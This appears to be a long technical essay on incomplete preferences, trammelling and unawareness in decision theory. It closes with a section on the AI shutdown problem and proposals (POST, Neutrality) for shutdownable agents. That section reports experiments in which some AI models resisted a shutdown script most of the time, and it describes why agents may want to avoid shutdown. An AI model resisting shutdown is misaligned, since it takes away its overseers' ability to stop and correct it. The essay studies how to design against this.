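Another argument is based on the reasons why someone lacks a preference between two options. Suppose someone can't choose between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. The plain gamble makes them a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The sweetened one makes them a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra $1 either way. Both gambles offer the same prospects of fulfilment, and the sweetened one offers better prospects of money, so nothing the person cares about favours the plain gamble overall.

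Their direct argument is that the agent should not care whether heads gives A and tails gives B, or the reverse. Suppose A is eating an apple, B is eating an orange, and a third outcome, eating poison, is worse than both in every way. There is no gap between an apple and poison, so the agent should be indifferent about which of two equally likely states gives it the apple and which gives it the poison. The same goes for an orange and poison. The next step uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

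| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one before only by swapping poison with one of the fruits, so the agent should be indifferent between neighbouring gambles. By transitivity, it should be indifferent between Gambles 1 and 4. Both give poison in State 3, so that state can't affect the comparison. In the other two states, the gambles give an apple and an orange in opposite orders, so the agent must be indifferent to which state gives which fruit. Reversing the plain gamble, so that it gives B on heads and A on tails, therefore makes it neither better nor worse. The sweetened gamble is better than this reversed version on both heads and tails, so it is also better than the plain gamble.

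The argument relies on transitivity and on the Sure-Thing Principle, under which the agent should ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. A critic could reject either, or deny that the agent should be indifferent about where the poison goes. Francis and Gustafsson think that denying that indifference would mean giving up almost all reasoning of this kind, even where there are no gaps. That makes stochastic dominance the more attractive principle, though someone who doubts the Sure-Thing Principle when there are gaps can still reject the argument.

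The randomised pizza contract has the same structure as the sweetened gamble. It raises the chance of pepperoni at the expense of mushroom, so stochastic dominance favours it. But it doesn't replace mushroom with pepperoni in any of the 125 series of offers, because friends who hold mushroom accept pepperoni even without a contract. When the contract changes the topping, it replaces mushroom with anchovy, anchovy with pepperoni, or pepperoni with anchovy, and in each case the friends have a preferential gap between the two. If they followed Statewise Maximality, they could decline to sign.

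An agent that accepts stochastic dominance must prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one, but it can do so without forming any preference between A and B. Under u₁, A is still worth more than B+, and under u₂, B is still worth more than A+. The agent may take either option when choosing directly between A and B, A+ and B, or A and B+.

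## Options the agent did not foresee

Petersen and Chen's argument about known trees applies only to choices the agent foresaw when it planned. They claim that any later restriction was already present in the plans the agent started with. But an agent may reach a choice that none of its plans covered, and then it has no earlier plans to appeal to.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

Suppose a traveller books a safari and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the firm will later let customers change their bookings. This traveller is uncertain about the decision tree, but can treat the offer as a chance event and decide now how to respond to it. If the traveller has never thought of changing the booking, they are unaware of that part of the tree, so their plan ends with the booking.

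In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an unaware agent gives no credence to the possibility that an apparent end point is another choice. Awareness growth is the agent's discovery that the apparent end point is a choice. In a comment on the post, Petersen gives the same treatment to an agent that wrongly assigns zero probability to a future event.

He classifies cases by what the agent knows about the tree, whether the tree contains chance events, and, if the agent is unaware of something, whether discovering it gives the agent new options.

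| What the agent knows | Choices only | Choices and chance events |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tree | No trammelling | No trammelling |
| Every possible tree, with a probability for each | No trammelling | No trammelling |
| Only part of the tree, and the rest has no new options | No trammelling | Left open |
| Only part of the tree, and the rest has new options | Trammelling can occur, within limits | Left open |

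The verdicts in the top two rows are based on the conceptual argument about whole plans, which treats uncertainty about the tree as chance events. Petersen proved theorems for the bottom two rows, but only for trees without chance events. He later referred readers to a revised paper for his other proofs, but the results on unawareness remained in the original post.

### The same offer, foreseen and unforeseen

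One of Petersen's examples shows why a surprise differs from a chance event. Suppose an agent owns a painting, A, and can swap it for a sculpture, B. After the swap, a collector may offer to return the painting for $10, which would leave the agent with A−. If the collector makes no offer, the agent keeps B.

An agent that foresees the possible offer compares all three outcomes before acting. Petersen concludes that it may plan to end up with A or B but not A−, because A is better than A−. If it makes the swap and then always refuses the collector, it is only following a plan it chose freely.

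An agent that doesn't foresee the offer faces two separate problems. It first chooses between A and B, and later between B and A−. It has a gap between the options in each pair, and it never chooses from all three. So if it always refuses the collector, this can't be because its original plans excluded A−, since none of them mentioned it.

Petersen's verdict on the agent that foresees the offer needs a qualification. The table gives each plan's expected value under u₁ and u₂, the utility functions from the earlier examples.

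| Plan | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 2 | 2 |
| Swap for B and refuse any offer | 0 | 4 |
| Swap for B and accept an offer that is 90% likely | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Swap for B and accept an offer that is 10% likely | 0.1 | 3.7 |

If the offer is 90% likely, planning to accept it is worse under both functions than keeping A, so maximality rules that plan out. If the offer is only 10% likely, the plan will probably give the agent B. The agent can't rank this gamble against A or a guaranteed B, so maximality permits it. With these numbers, the agent may plan to accept A− whenever the chance of an offer is below two-thirds.

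### When the tree grows but the options do not

Suppose an agent chooses from a menu of A, A− and B. It may take A or B, and it takes B. It then discovers that it can return B and choose again between A and A−. It may keep B or exchange it for A, which it thought it had lost, so it is as free as it was at the start.

Petersen proves that this holds in general when there are no chance events and awareness growth brings no new options. His proof relies on Set Contraction, the property that an option permissible on one menu stays permissible when other options are removed. Maximality has this property because if the agent prefers nothing on a menu to A, it still prefers nothing to A after other options are removed. Bradley showed that strong maximality has the property too, even when preferences are not transitive.

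The earlier proof for a known tree without chance also applies here. The growth adds new routes but no new options, so every option the agent can now reach was on the original menu. By Set Contraction, any of these that were permissible at the start remain permissible. The agent also picked a permissible option and can still keep it, so clause (b) of DSM rules out any option that was not permissible at the start. The permissible options after the growth are therefore exactly the originally permissible ones that the agent can reach, and its earlier choice has not made any of them impermissible.

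The agent still can't choose freely across every gap. Suppose it again takes B from the menu of A, A− and B, but then finds it can exchange B only for A−. It has to keep B, even though it has a gap between B and A−. By Petersen's count it has still lost nothing, since A was on the original menu and A− was never permissible.

### When the agent finds that it could have done better

An agent can regret a choice when it learns of an option it did not foresee. Suppose it can take A now or visit a shop that it believes sells only B. It takes A, then learns that the shop also sold A+. According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the regret comes from the agent's ignorance, not from the gaps in its preferences. An agent that regarded A and B as equally good might have made the same mistake.

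Preferences that are not transitive can lead to avoidable regret. The teacher who treats overlapping scores as a draw prefers Dan to Eve and Eve to Fay, but has a gap between Dan and Fay. Suppose she must give a prize to Dan or Fay, and gives it to Fay. She then learns that she can transfer the prize to Eve, but no longer to Dan. If she transfers it, she may regret not having chosen Dan, whom she prefers to Eve. Dan is the only strongly maximal option of the three.

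A teacher with a transitive ranking would not have got into this position, even if her ranking were incomplete. If she ranked Dan above Eve and Eve above Fay, she would also rank Dan above Fay and would have given him the prize at once. Petersen assumes transitivity from this point on.

His definition of failure doesn't quite fit the example. Under this definition, an agent fails to be opportunistic under awareness growth if it ends up with an option that is not strongly maximal in the whole tree when a strongly maximal one was still available after the growth. The teacher hasn't failed by that test, because Dan was no longer available. But in a footnote he counts the case as a failure because the growth revealed nothing better than the options she already had. The footnote is closer to what went wrong, since she would have had no regrets if she had chosen Dan.

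### The swap that the agent must refuse

Transitivity does not prevent trammelling. Suppose an agent with transitive preferences swaps the painting (A) for the sculpture (B), unaware that another offer will follow. The collector then offers to return the painting for $10 (A−). The agent has never considered A− and has a preferential gap between A− and B. If it chooses by maximality, it may accept and end up with A−, although it could have kept A.

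Clause (b) of ordinary DSM is not designed for this case. It compares how plans stood at earlier points, but A− had no earlier standing. An early version of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* stated that DSM was opportunistic under all forms of awareness growth if preferences were transitive and there were no chance events. A later version leaves that claim out. Both versions give an extended rule, Global DSM, which attaches the new tree to the point that the agent has reached in the old one. An option in the joined tree has to meet two conditions:

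- The agent prefers nothing that it can still reach.
- The agent prefers nothing that it knew it could have had earlier.

In the painting case, the joined tree contains A, B and A−, and the agent can still reach B and A−. Both meet the first condition, because there is a gap between them. A− fails the second, because the agent prefers A and knew that it could have kept A. B meets both conditions, so the agent must keep B.

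Petersen accepts that this is trammelling. The agent's preferences allow it to choose either B or A−, but its earlier choice rules out A−. An agent that foresaw the offer would have accepted this restriction when it made its first plan, but this agent couldn't have, because it didn't know the offer was coming.

The restriction is narrow. The table compares this agent with one that found the same sculpture in an attic and never had the chance to own the painting. Each gets one unexpected offer for B.

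| Unexpected offer | Agent that found B | Agent that gave up A for B |
|---|---|---|
| A− | May accept or refuse | Must refuse |
| A | May accept or refuse | May accept or refuse |
| A+ | May accept or refuse | May accept or refuse |
| B− | Must refuse | Must refuse |
| B+ | Must accept | Must accept |

Only the first row differs. If the agent had kept A instead of swapping it, the restriction would have applied to worse versions of B. The agent would have had to refuse B− but could still have accepted B or B+.

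The second condition covers only what the agent knew at the time. Suppose the agent gives up the painting and then learns that keeping it would have led to a choice between A+ and B+. If the rule took these options into account, B would fail because B+ is better, and A− would fail because A+ is better, leaving the agent with no permissible option. Global DSM avoids this by ignoring what the agent learns about branches it can no longer reach. Petersen notes that agents with complete preferences would face the same difficulty.

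### Does the surprise make a difference?

Consider three agents that take B and then refuse to swap it for A−. All three could have had A.

| What the agent knew when it took B | Trammelled, by Petersen's count? |
|---|---|
| It was certain that it would be offered A− | No |
| It saw A− on the first menu, but didn't expect a second choice | No |
| It had never considered A− | Yes |

All three agents turn down an option that they don't consider worse than B, because they could once have had A. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell them apart. If trammelling is a loss of permissible options, the third case is special, because the restriction was not there at the start. But Wentworth, who cares about what an agent does, has no reason to worry more about the third agent than about the other two.

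Gustafsson would object to the rule, since on his principle the lost painting should not affect the decision. But he couldn't blame the first swap, as he does in the single-souring pump, because this agent had no reason to expect the offer. The agent could then end up $10 poorer without having made a mistake in either swap.

Thornley points out that some losses result from ignorance, but this only partly excuses the second swap. The agent was ignorant when it gave up A, but once the collector makes the offer, it knows enough to avoid the loss by keeping B, which it does not consider worse than A−. An agent that wants to be opportunistic therefore has a good reason to follow Global DSM, even if rationality doesn't require it to.

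Oddly, though, an agent that foresees a small chance of the offer can have more freedom under ordinary DSM than an agent that has never thought of the offer has under Global DSM. With the numbers used earlier, an agent that gives the offer a 10% chance may plan to accept A−, and Petersen's consistency theorem implies that it may still do so when the offer comes. Under Global DSM, the agent that has never thought of the offer has to refuse it.

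The oddity disappears if the agent can randomise. Instead of planning to accept a 10% chance of A−, it could keep A with 10% probability, and otherwise take B and refuse any offer.

| Plan when the offer is 10% likely | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Swap for B and accept A− if offered | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Keep A with a probability of 10%, otherwise take B and keep it | 0.2 | 3.8 |

The second plan has the same chance of ending with B but replaces A− with A. A similar plan is available however likely the offer is, so an agent that can randomise must never plan to accept A−. E-admissibility gives the same result without randomising, because the plan to accept is not best under any single utility function u. If u ranks B no higher than A−, keeping A is better, and if u ranks B above A−, taking B and keeping it is better. Global DSM thus gives the same result as these stricter ways of planning, and the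 mismatch arises because maximality permits plans that are not best under any utility function.

### Surprises in trees with chance events

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen answers Wentworth's worry about small decision trees by pointing out that his own results assume nothing about the tree's size. He thinks his theorems about unawareness are particularly likely to apply to complicated real problems, because they allow the agent to be completely wrong about its tree. But real problems also involve chance events, which those theorems exclude.

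Petersen suspects that adding unforeseen options would not change his main conclusions, but it would at least require a more detailed rule. Suppose an agent passes up a coin flip between A+ and A−, takes B, and then sees that the flip would have given it A−. It then discovers that it can swap B for a slightly soured version of A, worth 1.5 under both u₁ and u₂. This is worse than the coin flip, which had an expected value of 2, but better than A−, which is worth 1. The agent must refuse the swap if the rule compares it with the gamble the agent gave up, but may accept if the rule compares it with what the gamble would have produced.

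Petersen thinks nobody has given a satisfactory full account of choice under unawareness, even for agents with complete preferences. One simple approach is to add a catch-all event to the tree, "something I have not thought of", and give it a probability. An agent could then prepare for surprises in general, for example by keeping money in reserve or preferring choices it can reverse. But it could not plan in detail for options it cannot describe, so when a surprise came, it would have to draw a new tree and plan again.

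An agent with complete and transitive preferences would not need the second condition of Global DSM to refuse the collector's offer. If it gave up A for B, it must rank B at least as high as A, and therefore prefer B to A−. An agent with a gap between B and A− has no such preference, so it has to take account of the painting it gave up.

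## The bounds on trammelling under unawareness

Under Global DSM, each option an agent gives up can rule out worse versions of it later. An agent that kept meeting surprises might therefore lose its freedom to choose across one preferential gap after another. Two theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Non-Trammelling and Bounded Trammelling, concern the freedom that remains after any series of surprises. Bounded Trammelling is Proposition 10 in one version of the post and Proposition 9 in another, so it is safer to cite the theorems by name.

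In these theorems, a gap closes when the agent's history makes only one of the two options permissible. The agent still prefers neither option to the other.

### Non-Trammelling

Suppose an agent has transitive preferences, follows Global DSM and faces no chance events. Whatever surprises it has met, it may take any option on its menu if:

- it has a gap between every two options on the menu; and
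- there is no option, on the menu or off it, that it prefers to any of them.

The second condition is demanding because it covers every option the agent has preferences about, including options nobody has offered it and options it has not yet thought of.

Global DSM rules out an option only if the agent prefers another option that it can still reach or knew it could have had. The agent prefers nothing to these options, so Global DSM doesn't rule them out. The same reasoning applies after any number of further surprises.

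The proof doesn't seem to use transitivity, but the theorem can fail without it. Bradley's teacher ranks Ann above Bob and regards Bob and Carol as equal, but she doesn't compare Ann with Carol, so there is a gap between them. Suppose she can give a prize to Ann or Bob, gives it to Ann, and then learns that she can transfer it to Carol. She ranks nobody above Ann or Carol, but strong maximality, applied to all three students, permits only Ann. She must therefore leave the prize with Ann, which closes the gap. If her preferences were transitive, she would rank Ann above Carol and there would be no gap.

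### Bounded Trammelling

Non-Trammelling applies to one menu at a time. Bounded Trammelling counts how many options stay open across all menus, but it also requires comparability to be transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y, and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z.

The options then fall into comparability classes, which are sets whose members are all comparable with each other and with nothing outside the set. In the running example, A+, A and A− form one class, and B forms another by itself. An option is class-optimal if the agent prefers nothing in its class to it, so A+ and B are class-optimal.

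Bounded Trammelling states that at least as many options stay open as there are comparability classes, whatever surprises the agent meets. The proof has four steps:

1. Every option is comparable with itself, and if X is comparable with Y, then Y is comparable with X. Since comparability is also transitive, each option belongs to exactly one class.
2. Take any class-optimal option. The agent prefers nothing inside the class to it and can't compare it with anything outside. So there is no option that the agent prefers to it.
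3. Suppose Global DSM rejected this option on some menu. The agent would then have to prefer something it can reach, or something it could have had, which contradicts step 2.
4. Each class supplies at least one class-optimal option, and no option belongs to two classes. So there are at least as many such options as classes.

The theorem gives only a lower bound because a class may have several options tied for best. The agent may still choose any of them, but a free choice between two tied options reflects indifference, not a preferential gap.

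A corollary is that any particular menu contains at least as many open options as class-optimal options. An open gap is certain only if the menu contains class-optimal options from two different classes.

Petersen illustrates the idea with options written as pairs, each made up of a class label and a score. The agent can compare two options only if their labels match, and it then prefers the one with the higher score. The top-scoring options under each label always remain open to the agent.

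### An example with eleven gaps

An agent has six options in three classes. Class A contains a5, a3 and a1, class B contains b4 and b2, and class C contains only c6. The number in each name is the option's score. The agent prefers a higher score to a lower one only within a class, so it does not prefer c6 to a5.

Eleven pairs of options come from different classes, so there are eleven gaps. Under Bounded Trammelling, the three gaps between a5, b4 and c6 cannot close, but each of the other eight can. In every row of the table, the agent chooses from the first menu without expecting a further offer, and when one comes, Global DSM makes the agent refuse it.

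| Gap | First menu | Agent takes | Surprise it must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| a5 and b2 | a5, b4 | a5 | b2 |
| a3 and b4 | a5, b4 | b4 | a3 |
| a1 and b4 | a5, b4 | b4 | a1 |
| a3 and c6 | a5, c6 | c6 | a3 |
| a1 and c6 | a5, c6 | c6 | a1 |
| b2 and c6 | b4, c6 | c6 | b2 |
| a3 and b2 | a3, b4 | a3 | b2 |
| a1 and b2 | a1, b4 | a1 | b2 |

The gaps in the last two rows can also close the other way. If the agent takes b2 when it could have had a5, it must later refuse a3 and a1. The other six gaps can close only in favour of the class-optimal option, because the agent prefers no other option to it and so never has a reason to reject it.

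No single history closes all eight gaps. As in the traveller's holiday example, which options the agent must refuse depends only on the best option of each kind that it knows it could have had.

| Best it could have had from A | Best it could have had from B | Off limits | Gaps closed | Gaps open | Gaps with both options off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a3 | b2 or none | a1 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| a1 or none | b4 | b2 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
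| a3 | b4 | a1, b2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| a5 | b2 or none | a1, a3 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| a5 | b4 | a1, a3, b2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The last column matters only if the agent has to choose between two options that are both off limits, as the traveller did under the memory rule when the firm cancelled the best holidays. An agent that can always keep what it has avoids this problem. Nothing it knew about when it made its last choice was better than the option it took. If a new offer is better than that option, then by transitivity nothing it could have had earlier is better than the offer.

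The table also shows that one refusal can close several gaps. An agent that gives up a5 for c6 puts a3 and a1 off limits, which closes six gaps. Petersen summarises his theorem by writing that trammelling "is bounded above by the number of comparability classes". That is misleading, since this example has only three classes. At least as many options stay open as there are classes, but the number of gaps that close can be larger than the number of classes.

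The protected gaps can be a very small share of all the gaps. Two classes of ten options each have 100 gaps between them, and if each class has a single best option, only one of those gaps is certain to remain. With a hundred options in each class, it is one in 10,000. How much this matters depends on which options the agent is likely to be offered. If it can usually get the best of each class, it will face the protected gap most often.

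### Which gaps can close

The reasoning behind Non-Trammelling also gives an exact test that doesn't need classes. With transitive preferences and no chance events, a gap between X and Y can close if and only if the agent prefers some third option to one of them but not to the other.

Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between X and Y, and prefers Z to Y but not to X. It can't regard X as at least as good as Z, because it would then prefer X to Y. So it also has a gap between X and Z, and may choose X when offered X or Z. If someone then unexpectedly offers it Y, it must refuse, because it could have had Z, which it prefers to Y.

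Suppose a gap has closed, so that the agent may take X but not Y. Global DSM must have ruled out Y because the agent prefers something it can reach, or could have had, to Y. The agent can't prefer that thing to X, or Global DSM would have ruled out X as well.

This test closely resembles the sweetening test, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that gaps will last. The A+ that reveals the gap between A and B also allows it to close, because an agent that gives up A+ for B must later refuse A. So some history can close any gap that a sweetening can reveal, provided the sweetened option might one day be on offer.

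### When classes do not exist

Comparability classes are easy to disrupt. Suppose the agent can compare one outcome with everything, such as a poison that is worse than every fruit. The agent can compare an apple with the poison and the poison with an orange. If comparability were transitive, it could also compare the apple with the orange. The same argument works for any other pair, so the agent's preferences would be complete. An agent with gaps in its preferences therefore violates the assumption if one outcome is worse than all the others or better than all the others.

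A large enough improvement has the same effect. Under the two utility functions from the earlier examples, B is worth 0 or 4. A version of A worth 5 under both would be better than B, so the agent could compare that version with both A and B. A and B belong to different classes only if no improvement to A would make it better than B. The traveller who has no preference between a safari and a scuba holiday with an extra $50 would presumably take the scuba holiday if it came with an extra $1 million, so Bounded Trammelling doesn't apply to that traveller.

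None of this conflicts with transitive preferences. An agent's preferences can be transitive when it prefers both fruits to poison and has a preferential gap between the fruits. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* notes that transitive comparability and transitive weak preference are not in general equivalent.

Suppose an agent scores options on two measures and weakly prefers one option to another only when it scores at least as well on both. Its options are (3,1), (1,3) and (0,0). It prefers (3,1) and (1,3) to (0,0) but has a gap between them. Counting classes goes wrong here however one does it:

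- If a class contains everything that a chain of comparisons connects, all three options belong to one class, because (0,0) connects the other two. The count is then one, which is too low.
- If each option gets its own group, made up of everything comparable with it, there are three different groups, which overlap. The count is then three, which is too high, because (0,0) has no protection.

For a menu of just (3,1) and (1,3), Non-Trammelling correctly gives two as the number of options the agent may choose. The agent has a preferential gap between them and prefers nothing on the menu to either, so it may choose either one. Whether it may still choose either from a larger menu depends on which options are added.

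| Option added to the three | Preferred to | Can the gap between (3,1) and (1,3) close? |
|---|---|---|
| (3,2) | (3,1) only | Yes, in favour of (1,3) |
| (2,3) | (1,3) only | Yes, in favour of (3,1) |
| (4,4) | Both | No |

Non-Trammelling doesn't cover the last row, because the agent now prefers (4,4) to both options. The gap between those two options still can't close in favour of either. If the agent could have had (4,4), it can't choose either of the lesser options, and if it couldn't, (4,4) gives it no reason to reject either.

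Agents that weigh several goods without a fixed exchange rate often have preferences like these. For these agents, the useful number is the number of options to which no other option is preferred, and Non-Trammelling is enough to show that the preferential gaps between those options persist.

### Classes with no best option

Step 4 of the proof assumes that every class has a best option, although the theorem doesn't list this as a condition. A finite class always has one, but an infinite class may not. An earlier version of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explicitly allowed classes so large that nobody could list their members. A later version of the proof drops those words but still doesn't require each class to have a best option.

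Suppose a traveller can't compare any scuba holiday with any safari, however much spending money comes with either, and there is no limit to the money. Another dollar would improve any holiday, so neither class has a best option. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee two open options, even though there are two classes, and every gap can close. For example, if the traveller turns down scuba with $101 for a safari with $100, they must then refuse to swap the safari for scuba with $100.

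However, the traveller always keeps some freedom to choose. Decision trees in this framework have finitely many nodes, so at any time the traveller has seen only finitely many offers. Suppose the best holidays they could have had so far are scuba with $100 and a safari with $50. They are still free to choose between any scuba holiday with at least $100 and any safari with at least $50. Surprises raise the standard that a new offer has to meet, but there is always a pair of possible offers that would meet it. The traveller will see such a pair only if new offers match or improve on the best past offers of the same kind.

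A limit on the money would restore a best option in each class, but the traveller might not know what the limit was. The same problem arises whenever agents are unaware of some options. An agent that thinks a5 is the best option in its class may later discover a7. In that case, the gap between a5 and b4 was never safe from trammelling, because the agent could give up a7 for b4 and would then have to refuse a5. To know which gaps will last, one would have to know all the options the agent might discover.

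### When the best options never appear together

Even when every class has a best option, the guarantee is of little use if no menu contains two of these best options. Suppose the agent in the example with eleven gaps was once able to have a5 and once able to have b4, and can always keep what it has. It must now reject a3, a1 and b2. If every later menu contains only one of a5, b4 and c6, the agent has to take that one. The three protected gaps remain, but the agent never gets to choose between the options they separate.

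Suppose instead that the best options do appear together. The agent may then choose any of a5, b4 and c6 that are on its menu, and nothing else. An agent with complete preferences that ranked these three options equal first would have exactly the same permissible choices. So in this case we can represent the agent as having implicitly completed its preferences, although *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* concludes that behaviour under the rule can't be represented this way. Bounded Trammelling rules out a strict ranking of the class-optimal options, but not a tie between them.

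A small sweetening would ordinarily show whether the agent is indifferent between two options, but a class-optimal option has no better version. A small souring would work before the agent knows that it can have b4, when it is still free to choose b2 over a5. It could not make that choice if a5 and b4 were equally good and b4 was better than b2. Once b4 has been available, the agent must refuse b2, so this test no longer works. An observer could still detect the preferential gap by testing a copy of the agent with no history.

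By contrast, the traveller with unlimited spending money has no safe gaps, but their choices can continue to reflect the gaps. They might choose a safari with $60 over scuba with $200, and later choose scuba with $200 over a safari with $70. Global DSM permits both choices if neither chosen holiday is worse than the best past holiday of its kind, but no complete and transitive ranking fits both.

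An agent that is free to choose between the top options of two classes may not vary its choice. Petersen grants that it might always take one option, always take the other, or switch between them. The other options on the menu could also influence its choice. In people, the attraction effect, which Gerasimou's model helps to explain, could make a5 more popular than b4 whenever a3 is also available.

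### Adding chance events

The theorems leave out chance events. If the agent can face gambles, the class assumption fails even when the outcomes themselves fall neatly into classes. Three flips of a fair coin give an example.

| Coin flip | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | a5 | b2 |
| Flip 2 | a3 | b4 |
| Flip 3 | a3 | b2 |

Flip 1 is better than Flip 3 on heads and the same on tails, while Flip 2 is the same as Flip 3 on heads and better on tails, so the agent can compare Flip 3 with each of them. But to compare Flip 1 with Flip 2, it would have to weigh the improvement from a3 to a5 against the improvement from b2 to b4, and an agent with no exchange rate between the classes can't do that. Comparability is therefore not transitive among these gambles, just as it wasn't among (3,1), (1,3) and (0,0). A longer proof would not be enough to extend Bounded Trammelling to chance events,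 because comparability would not sort the gambles into classes that could be counted.

The reasoning behind Non-Trammelling is easier to extend. If the agent prefers no alternative to an option, not even a gamble, then the option cannot be rejected by a rule that rejects options only when the agent prefers something else. This holds whether the rule compares the option with a gamble the agent gave up or with what that gamble would have produced.

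But fewer options may qualify once gambles are included. The earlier agent with no settled exchange rate does not prefer either bundle, (1,0) or (0,1), to (0.4,0.4), so with only these three options, the gap between (0.4,0.4) and (1,0) cannot close. If the agent judges gambles by expected value, though, it prefers a coin flip between (1,0) and (0,1) to (0.4,0.4), but not to (1,0), so the gap could close once the flip is added.

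Suppose the agent gives up the coin flip for (1,0), and then unexpectedly gets a chance to swap (1,0) for (0.4,0.4). It must refuse if the rule applies to the flip itself, but may accept if the rule applies to the outcome the flip would have produced. If the agent accepts Lederman's Negative Dominance, the flip doesn't remove the gap. So how many gaps remain depends on how the agent ranks lotteries and how it treats its past.

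### Using the bounds on known trees

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers the bounds as a fallback for readers who reject Petersen and Chen's conceptual argument about known trees. Wherever choice stays open under Global DSM as the agent's awareness grows, it also stays open under ordinary DSM when the agent knows its tree. So even readers who count every restriction in a plan as trammelling should accept that, if preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, DSM never rules out a class-optimal option the agent can still reach.

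Petersen uses the bound to answer a commenter who thinks an agent following DSM avoids losses only because it already behaves like a group of colluding subagents. He considers two options, X and Y, between which DSM never forces a choice. If one subagent wanted X and another wanted Y, they would negotiate a share of the picks. But the agent can pick X every time, pick Y every time, or switch back and forth, which doesn't look like the outcome of a negotiation.

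The reply is right about X and Y but doesn't address the commenter's example, in which the agent must trade A for B because it could then trade B for A+. The bound protects the choice between B and A+, which the commenter never disputed, but not the choice between A and B, because the agent prefers A+ to A but not to B. The bound also concerns only the options the agent may end up with, so it doesn't restrict the route the agent takes.

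## The shutdown problem in AI: why it matters whether gaps last

Petersen studied trammelling to support a proposal for AI agents that people could always shut down. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to run, so it may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a capable agent that has no such reason. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lists Elliott Thornley's three requirements: the agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

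Some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments. In one that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then told them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad considers this weak evidence of danger, because nothing harmful was at stake and clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance.

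### Why indifference is not enough

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is determined by when the agent shuts down. An agent with POST has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but never between trajectories of different lengths.

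Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it will shut down on Friday either way, it prefers making ten paperclips to making nine. But under POST it has no preference between making nine before shutting down on Friday and making a thousand before shutting down on Sunday.

Indifference would be too fragile for this purpose. If the agent regarded nine paperclips by Friday and twenty by Sunday as equally good, one more paperclip by Sunday would give it a reason to delay shutdown, and one more by Friday would give it a reason to hasten shutdown. Two theorems that Thornley cites show that, under fairly weak conditions, agents with complete preferences will usually have a preference about when they shut down.

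POST also requires gaps that last however much either option is improved. The traveller's gap between scuba diving and a safari is weaker, because adding enough money to one option would close it.

### Wentworth's visible gap

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth starts from the behaviour people want and works out what preferences could produce it. Let A and A+ be outcomes in which nobody presses the button, and B an outcome in which somebody does. People want the agent to:

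- pay a little to get A+ instead of A;
- refuse to pay to move between A and B, in either direction; and
- refuse to pay to move between A+ and B, in either direction.

If the agent had complete preferences, its refusals would suggest indifference between A and B, and between A+ and B. By transitivity, it would be indifferent between A and A+, and would not pay to get A+. So any transitive preferences that fit this behaviour must have a gap. A single refusal might only mean that the price was too high, so the argument requires low prices and enough different pairs of outcomes to rule that out.

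This is a stricter test than being free to choose either option. If an agent chooses by maximality and has a gap between A and B−, it may give something up to turn A into B, which leaves it with B−. Petersen accepts that being free to choose either option is not enough for safe shutdown. He uses this freedom to detect gaps in an agent that does not yet meet Thornley's other conditions. The proposal requires the agent to be free to choose between outcomes of different lengths, but the agent also needs a reason not to give something up to change the length.

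### Thornley's principle for uncertain choices

An agent in the real world rarely knows exactly when it will shut down, so it chooses between lotteries over trajectories. If it were certain that resisting shutdown would lead to one trajectory length and allowing it to another, POST would lead it to choose at random, and it would sometimes resist. Thornley argues that a competent agent always gives every length some probability, because no later evidence could raise a probability of zero. Resisting may raise the chance of a late shutdown from 1% to 99%, but it doesn't change which lengths are possible.

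His current principle for such choices is called Neutrality. Suppose lotteries X and Y give positive probability to the same lengths. The agent must choose X over Y if:

- for every one of those lengths, it weakly prefers what X gives it at that length to what Y gives it; and
- for at least one of them, it strictly prefers what X gives it.

The agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between trajectory lengths. In Thornley's example, the agent cares only about paperclips and would have to give up one to resist shutdown.

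| Option | Result if shut down at step 2 | Result if shut down at step 3 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but one that follows Neutrality allows it, because for any given shutdown time it makes one more paperclip by not resisting.

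Neutrality replaced a similar principle, Timestep Dominance. In the earlier version of the proposal, trainers would first give the agent gaps between lengths and then train it to follow Timestep Dominance. Thornley now derives Neutrality from the gaps and a further condition, that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to change their chances. For example, someone with no preference between ice cream flavours wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that selects one. A lack of preference alone leaves the agent free to choose either way, so the refusal comes from this condition, which Petersen's results don't cover.

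Neutrality often gives no verdict. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Earning now is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y),

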